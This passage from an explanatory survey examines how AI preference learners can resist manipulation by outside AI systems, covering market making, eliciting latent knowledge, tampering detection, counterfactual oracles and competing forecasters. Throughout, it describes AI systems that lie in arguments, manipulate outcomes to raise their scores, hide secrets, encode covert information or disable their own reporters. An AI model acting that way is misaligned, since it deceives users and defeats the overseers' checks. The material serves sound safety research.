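Hubinger concedes that market making could settle on a false belief if false arguments convince the person more than true ones. His main defence is cross-examination, in which a later version of the trader can question a saved copy of the trader that wrote each argument, or inspect the copy's internal workings. Exposing a lie would move the prediction back and earn a reward, so the trader should learn not to lie. This works only if the later trader can find the lie and the person accepts the correction. In a reply to readers, Hubinger said, without much confidence, that market making's stable point is probably better than that of a debate between two AI systems because it takes in more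 than two positions.

Market making could create an error that no outside AI has caused if there is an irresistible bad argument for the worse option. Suppose a user would rate option A at 0.80 and option B at 0.50, but one pitch would permanently raise B to 0.95 whatever else they heard. If a seller's AI made this pitch to a tenth of buyers, an ordinary forecast for B would rise only to about 0.55, and the learner would still choose A. A market-making forecaster would predict 0.95 for B because it predicts the user's view after every argument, including this one, so the learner would choose B even if nobody had ever made the pitch.

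One reader suggested that the trader's first message might persuade the person to give an extreme answer and ignore all later arguments. The forecaster would correctly predict that answer, and nothing said afterward would change it. The reader noted that debate has the same problem.

Another objection is that the predictions might never settle. If the forecaster always gave the right answer at once, the trader would earn nothing, so the trader might do better by being unpredictable. Suppose the person has to estimate how many of 1,000 coins landed heads, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. A trader that reveals one random coin at a time changes the person's estimate by 0.5 each time, and if the transcript has room for only ten coins, the forecaster never has reason to report the true total. Hubinger replied that a trader that chose its arguments for their effect on the forecaster's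 training would not be myopic in his sense. His critic thought that ordinary training might produce this behaviour anyway and that somebody should run the experiment.

Some questions may also take too long to settle. A few rounds of argument can easily bring a user to their final view of a laptop, but may not bring them to their final view of how to live. A reader asked what the forecaster would have output in 1690 if asked whether liberal democracy was a good idea, given that people are still arguing about it. Hubinger answered that this would depend on how neural networks generalise beyond their training, which he couldn't predict.

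### A first experiment with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested a simplified version on 16 language models in November 2025. A model gave a judgement with its reasoning and a probability. The same model, prompted to act as the trader, then wrote an argument intended to change that probability as much as possible, before returning to its first role and judging again. This stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the last judgement with that of the first.

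The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two kinds of moral judgement (ETHICS). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS: common sense | ETHICS: justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (five models) | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | -1.00 |
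| Qwen3 (seven models) | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama 3 (four models) | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | -0.86 |

Medium-sized models tended to gain most. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved by 11 to 18 points on all five tests, while the larger of OpenAI's two open models got slightly worse on four of them. Gho and colleagues suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments and that large ones have less room to improve. Across all models and tests, accuracy fell in 22 of 80 cases. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

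The experiment differs from Hubinger's proposal in almost every respect that matters for steering. It had no human judge, so the forecaster revised its own answer instead of predicting a judge's final belief. The researchers prompted existing models without training either role, so the trader never learned which arguments work. The arguments did not cite the forecaster's predictions on smaller questions, and there was no cross-examination. Since the baseline was the model's first answer, some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances to reason.

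The stopping rule was also loose, because it would count probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50 as settled even though they fall on both sides of an even chance. Both roles used the same model, so the trader had no advantage in knowledge or skill over the model it was trying to persuade, whereas a seller's AI might. Gho and colleagues assumed that both roles would act in good faith, and they say they did not explore deceptive traders.

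## Can the forecaster be made to report the tampering it predicts?

Amplification and market making both help the judge see through a deception. Another defence is to question the forecaster. If a seller's AI is going to delete every complaint from a review page, a forecaster that correctly predicts the clean page has probably taken the deletions into account. If the learner could extract this information, it could disregard approval based on the clean page, even if nobody caught the seller's AI.

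In the purchasing example, greater accuracy let the seller's AI steer the learner's choice. Here accuracy could help, because a forecaster that models the seller's AI well has more to report. But it is hard to get an honest report when nobody can check it.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, the *reporter*, to the SmartVault's forecaster. The reporter draws on the same internal calculations but answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would supply wrong answers in cases where the footage fools them, so they would train the reporter on easy cases where any tampering is obvious, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault. The researchers hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

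At least two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the forecaster's own picture of events into human terms. A *human simulator* looks only at the vault's actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. They disagree only in cases that the training leaves out:

| Event | Predicted footage | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
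|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put (in training) | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering (in training) | A crooked picture of a diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it after perfect tampering (not in training) | A diamond | No | Yes |

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator over the direct translator. If clever tampering fools people in 100 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 answers, while a perfect translator matches only 9,900. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and using AI critics to point out how the person might be mistaken. This could remove the simulator's advantage, but it would not make training favour the translator.

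Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess, and an AI system capable enough to act optimally however conditions change. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every such system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the system may still simulate the evaluator, unless the training method has a way to choose between systems that perform equally well.

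If an outside AI consistently fools the people who train a reporter, failure is therefore certain rather than just possible, at least for the ideal systems in the theorem. The second theorem gives no probability of failure, and training might usually produce an honest reporter. It also does not rule out methods that examine how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

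*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, giving it that quality as an input, and then asking for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. No ideal evaluator gives feedback during training, so the model has to extrapolate from the imperfect ones. It might extrapolate to true answers, or to the answers that a very careful person would approve, and perfect tampering would still fool that person.

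### When the forecaster and the user divide up the world differently

Christiano also describes a related problem that can arise even if people never give a wrong answer. A forecaster may represent the world in concepts that its user doesn't share. For example, it might track the position of every atom in a room, while the user thinks about diamonds and thieves. A direct translator then needs a dictionary, $c$, that turns each of the forecaster's internal states, $z$, into the human description of the same situation, and this dictionary could be extremely complicated.

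There may be a simpler way to get from one description to the other. The reporter can use the forecaster to generate the observations that would follow from $z$, written $O'(z)$, and then infer what a person would conclude from them:

$$c^*(z) = P(s \mid o = O'(z)).$$

This shortcut needs only the person's picture of the world and the forecaster's predictions, so training may find it before it finds the dictionary. But if two states produce the same observations, the shortcut can't distinguish them:

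$$O'(z_1) = O'(z_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c^*(z_1) = c^*(z_2).$$

Whoever controls the observations therefore controls the reporter's answer. Suppose a user thinks that 2% of review pages without complaints are censored (an invented number). If the seller's AI produces such a page by deleting complaints, a reporter that uses the shortcut will give a 98% probability that the page is complete, even if the forecaster's own calculations make the deletions practically certain.

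Christiano wasn't confident that the shortcut would be simpler, and thought the dictionary might be manageable. He also considered having AI assistants gather so much extra evidence that simulating all of it would be harder than translating. But he found it strange to need new sensors to extract information that a model already had. In their joint report, Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right dictionary *ontology identification*, and say they can't tell whether it makes up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

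### Training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. A successful counterexample shows that the strategy can't be guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in an ordinary shop. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some strategy can survive every counterexample at perhaps 50%.

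In one strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. In training, a reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

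The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check all 100 flaws. This reporter passes the training but fails when a more capable AI exploits a physical effect that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people about more such effects, but a forecaster may still learn facts about the world far more easily than anyone can explain them.

For a purchasing assistant, this strategy may be good enough. Deleted complaints and invented customers are easy to understand once somebody points them out, so a reporter that simulated a very thorough investigator would catch most of them.

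Another strategy exploits the order of the forecaster's calculations. It has to calculate that a thief takes the diamond before it can calculate everything the camera will show afterwards. A human simulator needs the whole video, because a later clue might reveal the theft. A penalty for relying on late calculations should therefore favour the direct translator.

The breaker responds with a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, the forecaster can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet predict whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict either the truth or people's belief will output "safe". Similarly, a seller's AI could take control of the reviews before deciding which goods to ship.

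The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals from other researchers for a prize competition in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. The Center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, but found no strategy that worked in every case.

One winning idea relies on continuity. In an imagined series of robberies, the thief raises a false screen in front of the camera twice as fast each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator outputs "stolen" every time, while the human simulator switches to "safe" once the screen becomes too fast to see. Training could penalise such jumps. However, a small change inside the forecaster may correspond to a large change in the world. If the forecaster stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" can change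 the diamond from safe to stolen, and an honest reporter's answer must then jump too.

Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the forecaster's internal state. Honest answers should contain more useful information than guesses about what a person would think. But the reporter can also encode information in its choice of words or in made-up answers about things nobody has observed, such as events on the far side of the moon. The reporter could then help the second AI while still misleading the user.

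### How well does tampering detection work?

Experiments have addressed the less demanding question of whether a detector can find tampering in cases that researchers constructed. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four collections of text examples for this purpose. In one, short Python programs represent the vault. A diamond starts in a list, a robber may remove it, and three measurements then check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". Some programs fake all three measurements, for instance by adding a rock as hard as a diamond and overriding the function that prints the vault's contents.

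The detector starts from a model that predicts the measurements accurately, including the fake ones. It also gets simple examples free of tampering, but no correct answers for the harder ones. Roger and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

The collection closest to preference learning contains stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. GPT-4 predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. In some stories the AI forges this evidence, for example by making a fake copy of the website. As in the purchasing example, the detector has to distinguish a good result from a forecast that someone will see signs of a good result.

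The most successful technique on these stories looked for signs of tampering in the model's internal representations. Roger and colleagues trained it on examples whose measurements disagreed, since these often come from tampering that only partly worked. It beat the simple baselines but was far from perfect. It might also work less well against an outside AI that rarely fails, which would leave few partly successful attempts to learn from. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the baselines, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to the best achievable score. None helped much on a collection of examples about whether computer code was correct.

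Later results are better in some cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual internal activity in models that had deliberately been given odd habits. Their detectors worked very well on some tasks, but no single detector worked across all the models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful when little is at stake.

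*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead tests whether trusted examples can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. It reports an AUROC of at least 0.98 for detecting several kinds of backdoor in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The method worked even where attackers had disguised the model's internal activity to defeat other detectors. But a backdoor makes the model behave abnormally, whereas a forecaster can predict a censored review page by its usual methods. The evidence that the method detects anything other than backdoors is still preliminary.

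Even a detector with a score of 0.98 raises many false alarms when tampering is rare. If its outputs follow bell curves of equal width for honest and tampered cases, then catching 90% of the tampering means also flagging about 5% of honest cases. If a seller's AI tampers with one purchase in 1,000, about 98% of the alarms will be false. A purchasing assistant could manage this by checking a second source for the roughly 53 purchases in every 1,000 that it flags, but false alarms would be too frequent for a system that had to stop work at every alarm.

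### Getting a model to reveal what it has learned

Some researchers have questioned models about facts the models use but deny knowing. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of model to hide a word, another to hide an encoded instruction and a third to hide the user's gender. The third is the most relevant to preference learning. One version gave advice suited to a woman and another gave advice suited to a man, but both denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

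A smaller model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The most effective methods needed no access to the internal workings of the model with the secret. The researchers could begin that model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue, or have it write the user's next message. With these methods, the auditor guessed the gender or the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time. No method worked well on the hidden word when the auditor asked about it directly.

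Inspecting the models' internal activity also helped, but less. A model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, so there may be nothing for inspection to find. The group's earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), had uncovered a hidden word both by questioning and by inspection. In a draft of the later paper, inspection again looked very effective on the hidden-word model. The researchers then realised that training on a small, specialised set of examples had made the secret unrealistically easy to find, and they corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

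These results show that auditing methods can recover a fact even when the model denies it. But the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell which methods worked. A learner looking for an unknown form of tampering would have neither advantage. Also, unlike a model that keeps a secret, a human simulator never draws on the forecaster's information about tampering when it answers, so getting past a refusal won't help.

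Any tamper check also has to keep working when the system that contains it changes. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers AI agents that edit their own harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools and tests. Later versions inherit the edits, so tampering can persist and later tampering can build on it. If such an agent disabled its reporter once, every later forecast could go unchecked.

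### Defining preferences through predicted future people

A reporter that answered every plain factual question honestly still couldn't say what its user ultimately wants. Christiano and colleagues call their limited goal *narrow elicitation*, meaning honest answers to unambiguous questions that the user already understands. They think it may be enough, because the user can leave the difficult questions to wiser future versions of themselves. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

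1. The AI considers many possible futures, each containing a version of the user as they would be in 24 hours.
2. With the reporter's help, the present user checks simple things about each version, such as whether they have eaten and nobody has hurt them. The user then picks the one they would most like to decide for them.
3. The AI predicts which later version this delegate would choose in turn, and repeats the process many times.
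4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

If $H_t$ is the delegate at step $t$ and $U_{H_t}$ measures that delegate's preferences, then

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_H U_{H_t}(H), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a U_{H_{\text{final}}}(a).$$

In practice, the AI couldn't predict a distant delegate's opinions in any detail. Christiano and colleagues expect it to need only the simpler prediction that future people will want to be safe and to have kept their options open. Small errors could still add up over the many steps, but they point out that people already take this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they become.

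The proposal is an extreme case of learning preferences from a forecast, because it defines the user's values as whatever the AI predicts somebody will say after a long series of changes. This gives the AI a reason to make future people easy to please. To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues want each future to be judged by someone who doesn't live in it, so that making its people artificially content doesn't improve the judgment.

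That leaves manipulation by others. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A check on food, health or safety could not have revealed a problem at any point.

Christiano and colleagues would deal with this by considering all the other advertisements the person might have seen. The person had no strong preference between them beforehand, and nearly all of them lead to a future self who thinks the paperclip plan is bad. Averaging over these future selves gives the one unusual result very little weight.

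The purchasing example shows how far this would help. Suppose the buyer of B could receive any of 20 sets of messages from the seller and doesn't mind in advance which. If one set would raise the rating from 0.50 to 0.95 and the others would have no effect, the average is

$$\frac{0.95 + 19 \times 0.50}{20} \approx 0.52,$$

so the assistant buys A, which is worth 0.80. If 15 of the 20 sets would work, the average is about 0.84 and the assistant buys B. Averaging therefore protects against a rare, carefully chosen message, but not against a product that almost any sales pitch can make people love.

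It can also discard good influences. A truthful article that changes the mind of the few people who find it looks like the paperclip advertisement, because both lead to a conclusion that most versions of the person would reject. Christiano and colleagues raise the similar problem that if most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, averaging over atmospheres would favour the judgement of the mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those people are used to. They also admit that the method needs an AI that can say what an attacker might have done differently, which may be harder than reporting what the attacker did.

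### Hidden facts and value judgements

A direct translator could report whether somebody has swapped a camera feed, because that is a factual question, but whether a persuasive conversation was manipulation is only partly factual. A reporter might reveal that a seller's AI wrote 500 versions of a message, sent the one with the highest predicted effect, left out a safety recall, and changed a choice the user would otherwise have made. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the influence was legitimate. They might agree about the recall but not about the 500 versions, especially if the sender were a doctor persuading a reluctant patient to take a necessary medicine.

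Better translation between the forecaster's concepts and the user's would not settle such a disagreement, which also appears in the competing definitions of manipulation described earlier. Christiano and colleagues consider asking for a more ambitious reporter that could identify influences the user wouldn't approve of, but they doubt that their methods could produce one.

If the user gave instructions in advance, as suggested earlier to guard against a seller's messages, an ordinary reporter would have a factual question to answer. For example, if the user had said that a concealed safety recall should count against a later rating, the reporter would only have to say whether the seller's AI concealed one. But a seller's AI that knew the instructions could look for a form of influence they didn't cover.

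## Does it help if the forecaster has no stake in the outcome?

Questioning a forecaster about tampering is less useful if the forecaster itself is influencing events. It may have an incentive to do so, because a forecaster scored on accuracy can score higher by making the world easier to predict. Researchers have proposed several designs that remove this incentive. But an outside AI would still have its own incentives, and a forecaster with no stake in the outcome will predict that AI's influence as faithfully as anything else.

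### When a forecast changes the outcome

A *performative prediction* changes the outcome it predicts once someone publishes or acts on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose one type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which is wrong and denies the patients extra care.

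A forecaster can also influence a choice between options. Hudson uses an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010, which also works for a preference learner. Suppose a user would approve of option A with a probability of 50% and option B with a probability of 25%. The learner asks for a forecast of each and picks the option with the higher one. The forecaster then receives a *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it is honest, the learner picks A, and its expected score is

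$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69.$$

If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance and is honest about B, the learner picks B. The expected score rises to

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 \approx -0.56.$$

The user approves half as often, but the forecaster does better because a 25% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance, and nobody tests its false claim about A.

The log score is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives honest forecasts the best expected score as long as the forecasts don't affect the outcome. Ordinary training on past records doesn't reward a forecaster for changing the future. But Hudson points out that a forecaster could still do this if it searches for high-scoring answers, if developers or markets keep whichever forecaster scores best, or if habits learned from past records carry over to a setting where forecasts affect outcomes.

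A forecaster like this would also have an incentive to help some outside AI systems. If a seller's AI gets nearly every customer to give the same rating, those ratings are very easy to predict, so the forecaster would gain by sending that AI more customers.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and this one earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

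1. People ask about something measurable, $Y$, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces a forecast, $f$.
3. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* hides the forecast from everyone. An automated system waits for the true value of $Y$ and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the forecast afterwards.

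If $E$ is the erasure, and $I_E$ is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, the reward and the best forecast are

$$R = I_E\,S(Y,f), \qquad f = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid E].$$

A coin flip decides whether anyone sees the forecast, and the oracle is scored only when no one does. The forecast can't affect $Y$ in those cases, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing a manipulative one. Christiano's scheme uses a similar coin flip to decide when to consult a human, which happens rarely.

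Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and the actual profit after people read this was 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others. A forecaster that accounted for its own effect would instead look for a value that confirms itself:

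$$f = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = 10.5.$$

The oracle's 6 therefore accurately answers a question about a different world. *Contest*, a forum post offering prizes for good questions to ask such an oracle, concedes that the oracle's answers may not mean anything real to us.

The oracle also learns slowly. If the system hides one forecast in 1,000, it needs a million questions to produce 1,000 training examples. Each example also needs a real outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment even when the forecast is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides forecasts only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to choose its answer. No real forecasts have to be hidden, but the answers depend on how well that model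 represents a world in which nobody reads them.

In a forum discussion titled *oracle paper*, a critic asked whether the proposal assumes that the AI will "play nice". The reply was that designers choose the reward and can limit it to a single question. This choice determines what training rewards, but a capable system might still come to care about something else. The design also doesn't check what the answers contain, so a half-trained oracle could produce a harmful answer by chance.

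A purchasing assistant could use a counterfactual oracle to forecast its user's rating after 30 days. In erased cases, the assistant would have to choose products without seeing the forecasts, and sometimes buy B so that there was a rating to score B's forecast against. But the seller's AI would still contact those buyers as usual. In the earlier example, where the seller's AI succeeds 80% of the time, the oracle would learn to forecast 0.86 for B and 0.80 for A, and the assistant would still buy the wrong product. Erasure removes only influence that passes through the forecast, such as the seller's AI reading the forecasts and focusing on customers who were likely to be disappointed.

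### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy lets the learner read every forecast but takes away the reward for influencing its choice. At least two forecasters predict what would follow from each possible action. The learner acts, and each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If $p_{i,a}$ is forecaster $i$'s prediction for the chosen action $a$, $y$ is the outcome, $s$ is a proper scoring rule and $n$ is the number of forecasters, then

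$$S_i = s(p_{i,a},y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i}s(p_{k,a},y).$$

The scores always add up to zero. Steering the learner toward a predictable option raises everyone's raw score equally, so nobody gains from it.

The learner also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, it takes the most favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. Suppose one forecaster again gives A a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%. The learner still picks A, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is about -0.22, compared with zero if it had been honest. If the dishonest forecaster instead exaggerates B's chance to 60%, the learner picks B, but that forecaster's expected score is about -0.25, which is also below zero.

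Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. The learner picks its truly preferred option in every equilibrium, though there may be more than one. Forecasters may still be inaccurate about options the learner doesn't choose, unless it sometimes chooses at random. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can give the required incentive, so developers shouldn't expect that incentive to arise by accident.

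Hudson ran the experiments in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training reward forecasters for their effect on the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off early. With the rule, overall accuracy and the benefit both kept rising. The rule also reduced manipulation in forecasters that had already learned it. Training two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other removed more of the manipulation than just removing the reward for it.

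The theorems assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, although the experiment with slightly different predictions suggests that small disagreements are tolerable. Hudson hasn't tested the method on real data.

When a seller's AI persuades users, the true probabilities include the effects of that persuasion, so competition makes both forecasters report the inflated rating for B. The scores also don't reveal planted evidence if both forecasters learn from the same fake reviews, because they make the same mistake and both score zero.

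The seller could also corrupt one of the forecasters. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, but a corrupted one might accept a bad score to get B sold. Since the learner believes the most favourable forecast for each option, one exaggerated forecast for B would be enough to sell it. Averaging two forecasts, which Hudson also considers, doesn't necessarily solve this. If the honest forecaster gives A 0.80 and B 0.50, and the corrupted one gives A 0 and B 1, the averages are 0.40 and 0.75, and the learner buys B.

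### Training that ignores consequences

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a forecaster from developing goals. Their *Scientist AI* estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. They put any goals in separate software that people can inspect, including a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much.

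The central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which may reward a forecaster for correctly predicting the consequences of its answers, but never for causing good or bad ones. Developers may add the observed results to the data for a later training run, but may not use them to choose between versions of the current forecaster. A company would break this rule if it tested two forecasters on real customers and kept the one that led to higher ratings.

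Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ relabel possible futures without changing the past or any probability that the forecaster starts with, and let $J(Q)$ be the training loss of forecaster $Q$. Then

$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q).$$

If a user is initially equally likely to end up loving jazz or folk music, swapping the two futures shouldn't change how training treats the forecaster. A loss that favoured forecasters for turning users into jazz fans would fail this test. The training steps must satisfy a similar condition.

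The protection covers only outcomes that such a relabelling would move. In one of the paper's examples, a position moves left or right along a line, partly in response to forecasts. A mirror symmetry rules out a forecaster that steers the position toward +5 from both sides, but not one that steers it toward zero. Bengio and colleagues also say that the condition is hard to check from a forecaster's answers.

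#### The argument for accuracy

Much of what people write is false or insincere, so a system that learns to continue their text may learn to write the same way. The Scientist AI's data therefore separate facts from claims. For example, a review that calls a laptop silent is recorded as "this account wrote that the laptop is silent", which is true even if the laptop is noisy. Whether the laptop is silent is an unobserved variable, which the forecaster is trained to consider as a possible explanation of the review.

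The forecaster's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining its initial assumptions with all the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will approach this target with enough computing power, and that confident mistakes relative to the target will become very rare. They assume that:

- the range of explanations that the forecaster considers includes a correct one
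- the data are informative, and nobody has selected them to produce a particular effect
- facts usually explain what people say better than explanations based only on what other people have said
- the forecaster learns what statements about unobserved facts mean
- training really does approach the target.

The proof depends mostly on the last assumption, because a forecaster close to its target can rarely be confident where the target is uncertain. The target itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

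#### The argument for safety

Training might still produce a dangerous forecaster by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly judging a harmful plan safe. Such forecasters should be rare among all forecasters with a similar training loss, and training has no direct reason to look for them. If $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous forecasters at any level of loss before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most $C$, then

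$$P(\text{dangerous forecaster}) \leq C \times R.$$

As an invented example, if $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the forecaster wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of forecasters made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

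The multiplication is straightforward, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Errors may not be independent, since a single blind spot could cause thousands of them. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. Finding many dangerous forecasters would show that $R$ is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

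The guarantee covers goals that arise inside the forecaster, but not manipulated data. Separating claims from facts should still weaken planted reviews, since a thousand fake accounts prove only that a thousand accounts made a claim. Persuasion is harder to guard against because the user really does rate B highly. The guardrail could withhold an accurate forecast of that rating if "the user buys a worse product" counted as a harm, but somebody would first have to define "worse" for a user whose tastes the seller has changed.

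### What would the user want without the influence?

A learner can try to avoid that problem by asking a different question. Instead of the rating that the user will give, it can ask for the rating they would give if the outside AI did nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[j \mid a,\,\mathrm{do}(m=m_0)].$$

Here $m_0$ means the outside AI takes no action, and "do" means changing $m$ while leaving everything that happened earlier unchanged. In the purchasing example, this gives 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, so the assistant buys A.

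Changing $m$ differs from looking at cases in which the seller happened to stay silent. Suppose the only buyers of B who receive no messages are those who blocked the seller because they were already unhappy. They might rate B at 0.30 on average, even though a typical buyer would rate it at 0.50 if the seller sent no messages.

The learner also has to decide which influences to remove. Suppose the seller's AI sends a sales pitch and a truthful repair guide, and the guide alone would raise the user's rating of B from 0.50 to 0.85. A looks better if the learner removes both messages, but B looks better if it removes only the pitch.

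With two persuasive sellers, the answer depends on whose influence the learner removes. Using the earlier numbers, in which each seller's AI succeeds 80% of the time, the forecasts are:

| Influence removed | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | A |
| B's seller only | 0.92 | 0.50 | A |
| A's seller only | 0.80 | 0.86 | B |
| Both sellers | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |

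The seller of B would therefore benefit from convincing the learner's designers that its competitor's messages are manipulation and its own are customer service.

One rule avoids judging each message separately. The learner compares its options while assuming that the outside AI behaves as it would if the learner took some default action, $a_0$:

$$\sum_m P(m \mid a_0)\,\mathbb{E}[j \mid a,\,\mathrm{do}(m)].$$

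This works well against threats, such as the vendor's AI slowing down a user's files after each trial of a rival product. If the default is to keep using the vendor's product, the files stay fast, so the learner evaluates the rival as if the threat didn't exist. It then learns what the user really thinks of the rival, though it still has to plan for the slow files. But the rule doesn't protect against advertising that reaches the user whatever the learner does.

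Even when a forecaster is clearly told to remove an influence, there may be no definite answer to what would happen without it. Without the seller's AI, the seller might hire human salespeople, or go out of business and never make B. The learner could assume that the messages vanish and everything else stays the same, but a user who asks for help and gets no reply may give B a low rating for that reason. These problems get worse the longer the influence lasts. A forecaster can plausibly remove a month of sales messages, but someone who has talked to an AI assistant every day since childhood may have no recognisable set of preferences without it.

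### Training on cases that never happen

If every buyer of B hears from the seller, no record shows how buyers would rate it if the seller left them alone. A forecaster could give any answer to that question without losing points. Hudson's competition wouldn't help, because it scores only predictions about things that happen.

The learner could create some of the missing cases by applying Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea to the seller's messages instead of the forecast. It would block the messages for a small random group of willing buyers and train the forecaster only on their ratings. The forecaster's best answer would then be the expected rating without the messages. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating the average to within 0.05 takes ratings from about 62 buyers who saw no messages. Blocking messages for 1% of buyers would yield that many after roughly 6,200 purchases.

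This is feasible for a popular product, but the seller's AI could respond by putting its pitch in the packaging or by persuading buyers' friends. The method also gives only averages for similar people, since no individual can both receive and not receive the messages. And nobody could use it to test a lifetime without AI influence.

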